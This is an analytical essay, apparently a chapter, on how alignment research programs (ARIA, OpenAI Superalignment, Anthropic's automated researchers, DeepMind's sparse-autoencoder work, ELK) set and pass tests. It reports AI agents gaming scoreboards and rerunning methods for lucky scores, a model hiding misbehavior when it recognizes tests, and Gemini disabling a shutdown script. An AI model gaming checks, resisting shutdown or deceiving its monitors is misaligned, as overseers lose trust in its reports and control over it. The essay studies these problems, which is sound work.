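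A first call for cybersecurity proposals closed on July 1, 2026. According to ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency will announce the winners in the coming months. It accepts further proposals at any time and reviews them each quarter, but expects to fund only a few more. The "blue teams" it selects will build security software with machine-checked proofs that rely on stated assumptions about what an attacker can do, and a separate "red team" will attack the result.

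In 2024 Dalrymple criticized red-teaming because it gives little assurance about anything the testers didn't try. It makes more sense here because the proof covers every case within its assumptions, so the red team can concentrate on the assumptions, where a verified system is most likely to fail. The exam is also hard to fake because the red team either gets in or doesn't, although ARIA chooses and pays both sides.

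The teams will work in eight-week cycles. A team that starts in January 2027 will have time for about six before the program ends.

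## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its four-year goal

Dalrymple wanted proofs so that people could use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a plan that depended on trust. Its new Superalignment team would build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, make sure it was trustworthy, and then have it work on aligning systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement, but the team lasted only ten months.

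### The announcement and the eight questions

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) was partly a job advertisement, but it contained answers to most of the catechism's questions.

| Question | OpenAI's answer in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Aim | Make AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent |
| Current practice | People judge a model's answers, which stops working once they can't tell good answers from bad |
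| What is new | An automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, scaled up with vast computing power |
| Why it should work | Promising early experiments, better metrics, and existing models to test ideas on |
| Who cares | Everyone, since superintelligence could disempower humanity or cause its extinction |
| Risks | No guarantee of success; models might undermine their own supervision |
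| Cost | 20% of the computing power secured so far, over four years |
| Time | Four years |
| Exams | No midterm; at the end, evidence that convinces other researchers |

The team had a clear aim and a definite deadline. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Leike narrowed the aim in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview from the same month. He said the team would work out how to align one AI system with one set of human values and leave the choice of values to others.

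The closest thing to a final exam was a footnote in which OpenAI wrote that solving the problem included giving evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. This is a reasonable standard, and harder to game than a benchmark. But OpenAI didn't say who would judge or what evidence would be enough, and Leike acknowledged that experts disagreed about how hard the problem was.

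He also gave a rough schedule. By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques could align the automated researcher, leaving mostly engineering work. By mid-2026 the team should have nearly finished the researcher, which would then help solve the rest by mid-2027. The test for the first milestone was whether the team would "feel confident" in its techniques. Leike added that the project could take longer if AI progressed slowly, because the problem would be less urgent. This was reasonable, but it made the deadline harder to miss. If the team missed it, OpenAI would have to tell the public.

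The team planned to train misaligned models on purpose and check whether its techniques detected them, which could have been a much better exam. Leike's example was a model that lies consistently in pursuit of something harmless, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. The researchers would know the right answer in advance, which is rare in alignment research. But OpenAI did not say how many of these models the team had to detect by 2025.

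One of Leike's biggest worries was that, without an exam, nobody would know how aligned a system was. He imagined a company that would lose a billion dollars for each week it delayed a release, with experts who were still worried but whose tests were inconclusive. The pressure to release would grow every week, and the experts would have no decisive evidence for waiting.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Leike, raised a more basic objection. An AI system that can solve alignment has to be clever, creative and good at thinking about misalignment, so anyone who has made it safe may have solved most of the problem already. Leike answered that the first system needn't be a superintelligence, or even pursue long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after reading a paper, and combine the results. It would then help to align a better version of itself,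 and the process would repeat. He also thought the team could give up some capability for trustworthiness, because the system wouldn't have to compete with other companies' products.

His answer makes the first step easier, but every later step in the plan still has to work, including those where people can no longer check the results. The team's first major paper was about that difficulty.

### A weak model teaches a strong one

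Nobody can yet test how well people supervise a superhuman system, because no such system exists. In December 2023 Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small AI model in the place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in the place of the superhuman system. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers to a task, and measure its accuracy. This is the weak performance.
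2. Have the small model label new examples, mistakes included, and train the large model on those labels. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The score is the share of the gap that the large model recovers:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

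Suppose the small model gets 60% of the answers right and the large model gets 90% right when it learns from correct answers. If the large model gets 75% right after learning from the small one, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points, and the score is 0.5. If it copies the small model exactly, including its mistakes, it gets 60% and scores 0. At a score of 0.8 it would get 84% right, making 16 mistakes in every 100 answers instead of the 10 it would make after learning from correct answers.

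The student can do better than its teacher because it is a large language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text before this training starts. It has probably learned a good deal about what makes an answer correct, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which of the things the student has learned are needed.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. The results varied a lot between tasks.

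| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, and over 40% across small gaps | A chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
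| Predicting which ChatGPT answer a person would prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings |

The confidence method produced the most striking result. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it as training the student partly on the teacher's label and partly on the student's own answer, rounded to a firm yes or no. The student can then keep its answer when the teacher is wrong. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the method raised the typical score on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

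The last row of the table matters most for alignment, because companies train their assistants on predictions of what people prefer. It also has the worst scores, and even the extra training added only 10 to 20 points.

Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models and that simple methods could improve on it a good deal. Both conclusions seem fair. But the paper had no pass mark as a midterm exam, because nobody at OpenAI had said publicly which score would justify continuing with this approach and which would justify dropping it. A score of 10% on the most relevant task could therefore count as a reason to carry on.

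### Why the test is easier than the real problem

The researchers gave their own reasons to distrust the analogy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so a model trained on human labels may learn to give the answer a person would give, errors included. Today's large models have had no similar training in imitating small ones. In the experiments, larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, so the test probably understates the danger.

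Today's large models have also been trained on a great deal of text by people who are good at the tasks in the test. A superhuman system might have knowledge that nobody has written down, which could be harder to draw out. The researchers began to study this problem with image models. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach a newer model that had learned from unlabeled pictures, and the newer model still did much better than AlexNet.

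They proposed other checks, such as having third-graders supervise the strongest models to see whether the results looked similar. They wrote that strong benchmark results alone would never give the very high degree of trust that superhuman systems require. They did not claim to have a complete answer to what would convince them that they had a solution.

The score is also limited to accuracy, or whether a large model gives the right answer when its teacher often doesn't. It doesn't measure whether the model would give wrong answers on purpose, though OpenAI's announcement had listed models that undermine their supervision among the things that could go wrong.

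Computing the formula's ceiling also requires correct answers, which nobody will have for the tasks that matter most in the end, where people can't judge a superhuman system's work. Researchers can use the score to compare methods today, but they couldn't use it to certify the kind of system that Superalignment was meant to align.

### How the team ended

According to Fortune (2024), Leike resigned on May 14, 2024, right after Sutskever announced he was leaving. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

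The immediate dispute was about resources. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that its quarterly allocations never came close to the promised share and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike had complained publicly that his team was "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

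The promise was hard to enforce. One source said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. In that last case, OpenAI could have given the team very little until mid-2026 and still kept its word. ARPA-E avoids this problem by setting aside the full cost of a project at the start.

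The team had also lost Sutskever, its protector. He had voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and never came back to work after Altman's return. Five sources said the shortage got worse after that, though another said it had existed from the beginning. If the team's budget depended on Sutskever's standing in the company, its research results could not have protected that budget.

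As far as anyone has reported, no exam played a part in OpenAI's decision to close the team. The team had not failed a test, its one major paper was encouraging, and more than three years remained before the deadline. In reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety work needed rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean that the company would put more effort into testing the models it was developing and less into theories about future ones. That approach has some merit, because work on current models gets quicker and clearer feedback. OpenAI could have made this argument before closing the team and weighed it against what the team had learned.

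A written midterm might not have saved the team, since the executives who controlled the computing power could have ignored it. But a midterm and a clear budget together would have made it much easier to tell whether the research had failed or the company had not funded it. Fortune (2024) reported that by August, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, two of the paper's main authors, had also left OpenAI.

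### Claude agents raise the score

Kirchner and Leike returned to the problem at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. With Wen, Qiu and others, they wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to raise the score from the 2023 paper. The experiment comes close to the original plan, because AI systems did alignment research on a problem that the Superalignment team had chosen.

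The teacher was a very small open model, and the student was about eight times its size. Their task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each with its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and shared their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

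A score of 0.97 means that the student did almost as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The researchers then tried two of the methods on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code, which was still about twice the human result. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat data and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspected they had not adapted the method well, and they tried only one idea.

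The agents also found ways to raise the score that were unrelated to supervision. In the mathematics problems, the most common answer was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher and pick that one. In the coding problems, an agent could simply run the code. The agents could also use the scoring system to find the correct answers, which the researchers had hidden, because they could submit predictions as often as they liked. An agent could change one prediction, submit again, and learn the correct answer from whether the score went up.

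None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but they caught and disqualified the entries that used them. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict. Tests on harder problems of the same kind did not expose the shortcuts, because the shortcuts worked there too.

Even without tricks, a high score may be specific to the data and models used. Anthropic chose the task because it has a single, objective measure of success, and acknowledged that most alignment problems are much less tidy. The jump from 0.23 to 0.97 is good evidence that AI agents can do this kind of research quickly, but much weaker evidence that people are closer to supervising a superhuman system, since the experiment still differed from the real problem in the same ways.

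### Ten failures and a harder exam

A later experiment had better protection against these problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each kind, the agents tried to improve results on three to five public benchmarks at once. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero.

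The researchers hid one further benchmark from the agents and used it to check the results. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Finally, they used Petri, an auditing tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untreated model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The audits showed improvement in almost every case. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which supports Anthropic's earlier advice to use several.

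Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas. The agents overtook the best human idea in an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would score about 5 points above the average. Some agents reran an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. These reruns made up 26 of the 39 methods, out of 1,601, that Chen and colleagues flagged as cheating.

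In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is only slightly more capable. This is Leike's idea of one system helping to align the next. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an audit where the released model scored 72%. But this time the agent was trying to raise the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

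### What an imperfect score is good for

The best defense of these scores is that they only have to rank methods. A researcher choosing between two ways of training a model needs to know which is better, even if the score doesn't equal the true level of safety. If the test makes every method look 30 points better than it is, the ranking stays the same. Without a score, she would have to choose by intuition, and agents would have nothing to work toward.

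There is some evidence for this. Chen and colleagues found that audit results generally improved as benchmark results rose. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the method that did best on chat also did better on mathematics and code than the other method the researchers tried.

However, the ranking of methods can change. The confidence method that worked well for the largest students did slightly worse than plain training for smaller ones. The chain of models that helped with chess did not help predict people's preferences. When Chen and colleagues made some agents submit only unusual ideas, the resulting method for flattery beat the ordinary one on the benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untreated model.

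A score like this is therefore more useful for dropping methods than for certifying them. The test is easier than the real problem in several known ways, so a method that fails it will usually fail later too, though Wen and colleagues note that some ideas that fail on small models might work on more capable ones. Passing is weak evidence about the parts of the problem that the test leaves out. Once agents can try hundreds of methods against one score, methods that would fail later soon start to pass, an example of Goodhart's law.

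Anthropic hopes agents will find a weak-to-strong method that works across many fields. Developers could then use it to train the agents to judge research that has no clear score, which would connect the experiment to Superalignment's original aim. But this would require the method to keep working on tasks where nobody can check the answers.

### A new date for the automated researcher

OpenAI still wants to build an automated researcher. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, expected AI systems to work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and to do more advanced research by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had met the intern goal, by its own measurements. The company defines an intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some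 that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Leike had wanted the automated alignment researcher nearly finished by mid-2026, about 20 months before the new date. The target has also broadened, and the new system is meant to advance AI in general as well as alignment. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". In 2023 Leike expected the industry to automate ordinary machine-learning work anyway, and he thought his team's job was to automate the rest, including deciding which experiments would make progress on alignment.

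OpenAI has not published an exam for March 2028. Its post reports how much its researchers use AI agents, how many experiments they run and how often the agents succeed. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI admits that the easiest of these figures to collect are hard to interpret. The figures measure speed and usefulness, and none would show whether people could trust the system's work on alignment.

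OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of research work. Every type had grown since January, but high-level planning, the type closest to what Leike wanted to automate, still made up a minimal share of the output.

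## Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team without an exam, so nobody can say whether the research had failed. In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind published the result of an exam it had set for its own work. The team does mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining what a neural network does by studying its internal activity. It had spent much of 2024 on one tool, the sparse autoencoder. The researchers tested the tool on a task they had picked partly because they expected it to do well there. A much simpler method did better, and they gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

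### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. People can't read the list because each position in it, called a neuron, responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents many more concepts than it has neurons, and stores each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons.

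A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these concepts. It works like this:

1. An encoder turns the activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, z, called features. Nearly all of them are zero for any given word.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the features. Each feature j has its own direction d_j, and the rebuilt activations x̂ are the sum of z_j × d_j over all the features, plus a constant.
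3. Training adjusts both parts to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_j as small as possible. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders on a small version of Gemma 2, Google's open language model. Each layer of that version has 2,304 neurons. The autoencoders had 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 of them active at a time.

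To learn what a feature represents, researchers collect the texts in which it is most active and ask a language model what those texts have in common. Early studies found features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing that feature's activation made the company's chatbot mention the bridge in nearly every answer.

### What the researchers hoped for

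A complete and accurate set of features would let people read any activation in any model. They could then look directly for deception or a hidden goal instead of inferring it from behavior, which a model can fake.

This was reason enough to invest, and in an early progress update Google DeepMind gave its interpretability team's main goals as scaling autoencoders to larger models and doing basic science on them. The team measured its progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the activations with a given number of active features. It could use this measure to tell whether one autoencoder was better than another, but nobody could say how low the error had to be for the tool to be useful. Nor could anyone say whether some ordinary method already did the same jobs, so the team had not really answered the catechism's question about current practice.

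### The March 2025 test

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to reveal deception, they should already make possible something that was hard to do without them. The researchers wanted a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and was one where autoencoders might outperform other methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a chatbot.

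The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labeled examples and adds up the results. If the total is high, the probe classifies the prompt as harmful. The team expected the probe to do well on data like its training examples. But a probe has a weight for every neuron, so it can pick up accidental patterns in those examples. A classifier restricted to a few readable features should be less prone to this, so the researchers predicted that it would do better on unfamiliar data.

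The researchers built the unfamiliar data to be difficult. Both sets included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to count its words.

| | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Harmful requests from HarmBench, harmless ones from Alpaca | Harmful requests from AdvBench, harmless prompts that look toxic, an internal chat set |
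| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-play and a machine-generated suffix | Two others |
| Harmless requests about harmful text | Count the words; ignore one instruction in a list | Repeat it in capitals; find synonyms |
| Size | 4,046 training and 1,014 validation examples | 3,850 examples |

The team read the activations from one layer of a chat version of Gemma 2. It scored each method by AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

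The linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single feature could not fit the training examples. Classifiers with about 20 features learned the familiar data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, which was the opposite of the prediction. The researchers suspected that the autoencoders had missed concepts specific to chat, but training them further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

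They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations. On familiar data the score dropped by less than 0.003. On unfamiliar data it dropped by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and 0.039 with the retrained ones. The rebuilt activations had therefore lost some of the information about harmful intent, which hardly affected the score on familiar data.

The test had one design problem, because the probe scored 0.999 and no method could have beaten it by a useful margin. The researchers had said that coming close would be a good sign if the method was different enough from the probe, but autoencoders didn't consistently come close. A task on which the probe did poorly would have been a fairer test of whether autoencoders had an advantage.

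The autoencoders did help in one way, which was to help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could score well based on punctuation. The team removed this and similar differences, which improved the data for every method, including the linear probe.

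### From one bad result to a decision

This result was only one of the reasons the team stopped. Smith and colleagues called it disheartening but not enough to justify a change of direction. They gave several possible explanations and couldn't tell which was right. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would fail. Or the concepts may be there but today's autoencoders don't capture them cleanly, which better training might fix. They also said they were no longer sure an ideal autoencoder should beat a probe on unfamiliar data.

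The deciding factor was that other groups had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoders with ordinary classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They found no consistent advantage for autoencoders, even with few examples or wrong labels. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that asking a model to mention a concept worked better than strengthening the matching feature. Farrell and colleagues got poor results when they used features to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Anthropic researchers, however, found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biological misuse.

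These studies were less independent than they look. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy all co-wrote the March post. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Conmy worked with Farrell. However, the researchers had good reason to hope for the opposite result. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that promising early results kept disappearing when they looked harder for a good rival method, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

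The DeepMind team gave lower priority to basic research on autoencoders but kept using them, particularly to investigate strange behavior in models. It suspected that the field had invested too much in them, and said it might return to that research if someone made progress on the core problems. The team had no written stopping rule, and it ran the test after much of a year's work. A linear probe is an old method that takes little compute, so the team could have compared autoencoders with one much earlier.

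### A proxy task and two weeks

The Google DeepMind team turned this experience into general advice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). It had previously aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks, but now wanted researchers to start from a problem that matters for making advanced AI go well, which it calls the North Star. Researchers should then pick a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. They should try the simplest methods on it, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning and training a probe, before inventing new ones.

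This approach answers two of Heilmeier's questions before the work starts. Trying the easy methods shows how the problem is handled today, and the proxy task serves as the exam. A proxy task is suitable if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the North Star. Reducing an autoencoder's error does not meet this standard, as Google DeepMind says of its own work in 2024.

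For open-ended projects, the team recommends setting a time limit in advance, and aims for two weeks itself. When the time is up, the researchers should look for a proxy task that confirms what they think they have found, preferably after talking to someone outside the project. If they find none, they may extend the time once. This is close to a stopping rule, although the team also says that researchers who see signs of progress may continue. ARIA stopped its machine-learning competition because a colleague happened to ask about it, and this advice would make such conversations routine.

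Two examples show why the team trusts simple methods. Anthropic had tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found no misaligned behavior, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the activations connected with this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from comparing the activations for a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did not improve on it. In the other example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The DeepMind team read the model's reasoning, which was confused about whether to finish the task first. When the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

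The arithmetic from the invented $50 million program also favors short trials. Suppose a project would take a year and has a 10% chance of success, and that after two weeks 70% of the projects that would succeed and 50% of the rest look promising enough to continue. Even this poor test reduces the average work per success from 520 weeks to 400. If the projects that would succeed look no better than the rest after two weeks, and half of each continue, the average rises only slightly, to 540 weeks, but half the projects that would have succeeded are stopped. A team with plenty of other ideas can make up for that loss by trying more of them, but a field that depends on a few slow ones can't.

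In one such case described by Google DeepMind, a project supervised by Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, began with the vague question of what a chatbot's assistant character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction that seemed to represent that character. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started with proxy tasks. It thinks Lindsey's team can relax the rules because the team has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, though every team probably thinks its own judgment is good.

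The proxy can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model's reasoning openly mentions lying. It would do very well on a test full of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically.

### Was it the wrong exam?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argued that the negative studies had all tested tasks in which the researchers knew in advance which concept they wanted to detect, strengthen or remove. Other methods are good at these tasks, and a probe on the original activations starts with more information than the autoencoder keeps. They thought autoencoders were much better suited to finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

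Their main example is a study by Movva and others of which news headlines get clicks. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic modeling or simply asking a language model for ideas, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful. In another example, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a close relative of the autoencoder to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. The feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began a second line that would end in "rabbit". The researchers confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme by changing the features in further experiments.

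Errors are also less damaging in this kind of work than in detecting harmful prompts, where a missed prompt is a failure. A feature that suggests an idea can be unreliable, because the researchers can check the idea against the headlines.

The distinction seems right, though Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing which results were good, and they acknowledge that autoencoders are starting to do better on some known concepts too. The March post had already praised autoencoders for exploring unexplained behavior, and by December Google DeepMind was calling them a powerful tool for discovery. But their use for discovery also needs to be compared with other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also uncover accidental patterns in data, for example by looking at the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe. The headline study did compare its results with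 other methods, and one of its authors helped write the argument for discovery.

### The case for understanding everything

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, made a different objection in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He thinks fully understanding neural networks is still worth attempting. He compares testing a model's behavior to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a partial and often misleading picture, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. He also expects future AI systems to look very different from today's, and thinks people who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

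Gao agrees that a field needs feedback, and he proposes exams of his own. To test an explanation of a feature, researchers can use it to predict when the feature will be active, put the predicted values into the model and see whether it still performs as well. To test an explanation of a behavior, they can disable every part of the network the explanation leaves out. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each a sizable component of the network. Gao's group has explained behaviors of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen much smaller parts, but in models it built to be easier to understand, so the comparison is not exact.

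Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. A test that every method fails can't show which one is getting closer, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now. This answer to Heilmeier's question about exams is therefore incomplete, but it is much better than the autoencoder error that DeepMind used to track. One reader objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model, so full understanding is probably impossible. Gao concedes that it may be, and calls the goal a big bet with a big payoff.

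Another reader warned that if developers following the pragmatic approach train a model until a detector stops flagging bad behavior, the model may learn to misbehave in ways the detector misses. Deeper understanding of the model would give them a better chance of finding the cause of the behavior. The DeepMind team accepts that part of the field should pursue that understanding, and doubts only that one more researcher would do the most good there.

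### What the continuing work has found

Research on autoencoders has continued, including at DeepMind. Three weeks after *A Pragmatic Vision*, DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, evidently a successor to the collection of autoencoders that the team tested in March.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the usual measures of quality in two ways. They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked how many the autoencoders could recover. When some features appeared more often than others, as in real models, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly good.

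They then trained autoencoders on real models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts random. If the usual scores measure real learning, these versions should have scored much worse.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
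| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This suggests that an autoencoder can score well on these measures without having found the concepts the model uses, and that a team might learn little from improving the scores. It does not show that the features are meaningless, because in one of these versions training could still turn each random direction by up to about 37 degrees, enough to learn a fair amount.

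Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and reached conclusions close to those of Peng and colleagues. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the concept is already known, and trying directions taken straight from the activations when the goal is to control a model's output. They cite a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, on which such a direction scored 84.5 and an autoencoder feature scored 42.3. The two used different layers of the model, which may explain part of the gap. The reviewers recommend autoencoders when researchers need a reusable vocabulary for discovery or for comparing many questions.

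### Who had reason to stop

A probe is the first thing to try for detecting a known kind of bad behavior in a deployed model, and the evidence for this has grown since March 2025. For people building such monitors, the test was a good exam. It also gave a useful positive result, because a probe that takes little compute detected harmful intent better than the team had expected.

The DeepMind team was right to stop trying to improve autoencoders on its old measure. Later results from Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the measure was even less informative than the team thought. The researchers could use their skills elsewhere and easily return to autoencoders later, so stopping would have done little harm even if it had been a mistake.

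The test gave social scientists looking for patterns in text, and researchers who explore models without knowing what they will find, much less reason to stop. It also doesn't count against Gao's aim, because the failure of one tool is little evidence about whether networks can be understood. The suspicion that the whole field had overinvested may still be correct, but that depends on what else its researchers would have done, which no experiment on harmful prompts could measure.

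In alignment, the most worrying problems may be ones that nobody has thought to look for. Harmful intent in prompts was a convenient test because it had thousands of labeled examples, much as sonar was a convenient test for Heilmeier. Researchers can test whether a method finds unknown problems by planting a hidden goal in a model and asking others to find it, though Google DeepMind notes that in one such exercise some solutions came close to searching the training documents for anything suspicious. A better version would give half the teams autoencoders and the other half only the simple methods, and withhold the documents from both.

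## Alignment theory without experiments: ELK and agent foundations

Google DeepMind's team ran a linear probe and its autoencoders on the same prompts and learned that the probe did better. Researchers who worry about AI systems much smarter than people have no such system to experiment on. Two organizations have worked on the problem mainly through theory. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invented a test that needs only pencil and paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent years on theory without a comparable test, and stopped because it thought it was running out of time.

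### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to get an AI model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. The problem is usually called ELK. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery in which an AI system protects a diamond from thieves. It works like this:

1. A prediction model looks at the camera's video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterward.
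2. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best-looking prediction.

Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would still look perfect, so the search could choose that sequence as readily as one that stopped the thief.

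The prediction model must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. The obvious remedy is to add a part, called the reporter, that answers questions. Developers would train it on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope it also answers honestly in the hard ones.

But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" puts what the prediction model has inferred into human terms. A "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. They differ only when the video fools people, in which case the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone and the human simulator would report that it is safe. If people make mistakes in the training examples, the human simulator scores better, because it copies them.

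### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas with a two-role game. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that training would go wrong. The builder then explains what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead. If the builder can show that this counterexample is implausible, the breaker has to find another. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

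To win, the breaker has to describe a possible case, even an unlikely one, in which the model understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer and knew it was wrong.

| Builder's strategy | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train on cases that people find easy | The human simulator gets all of these right too |
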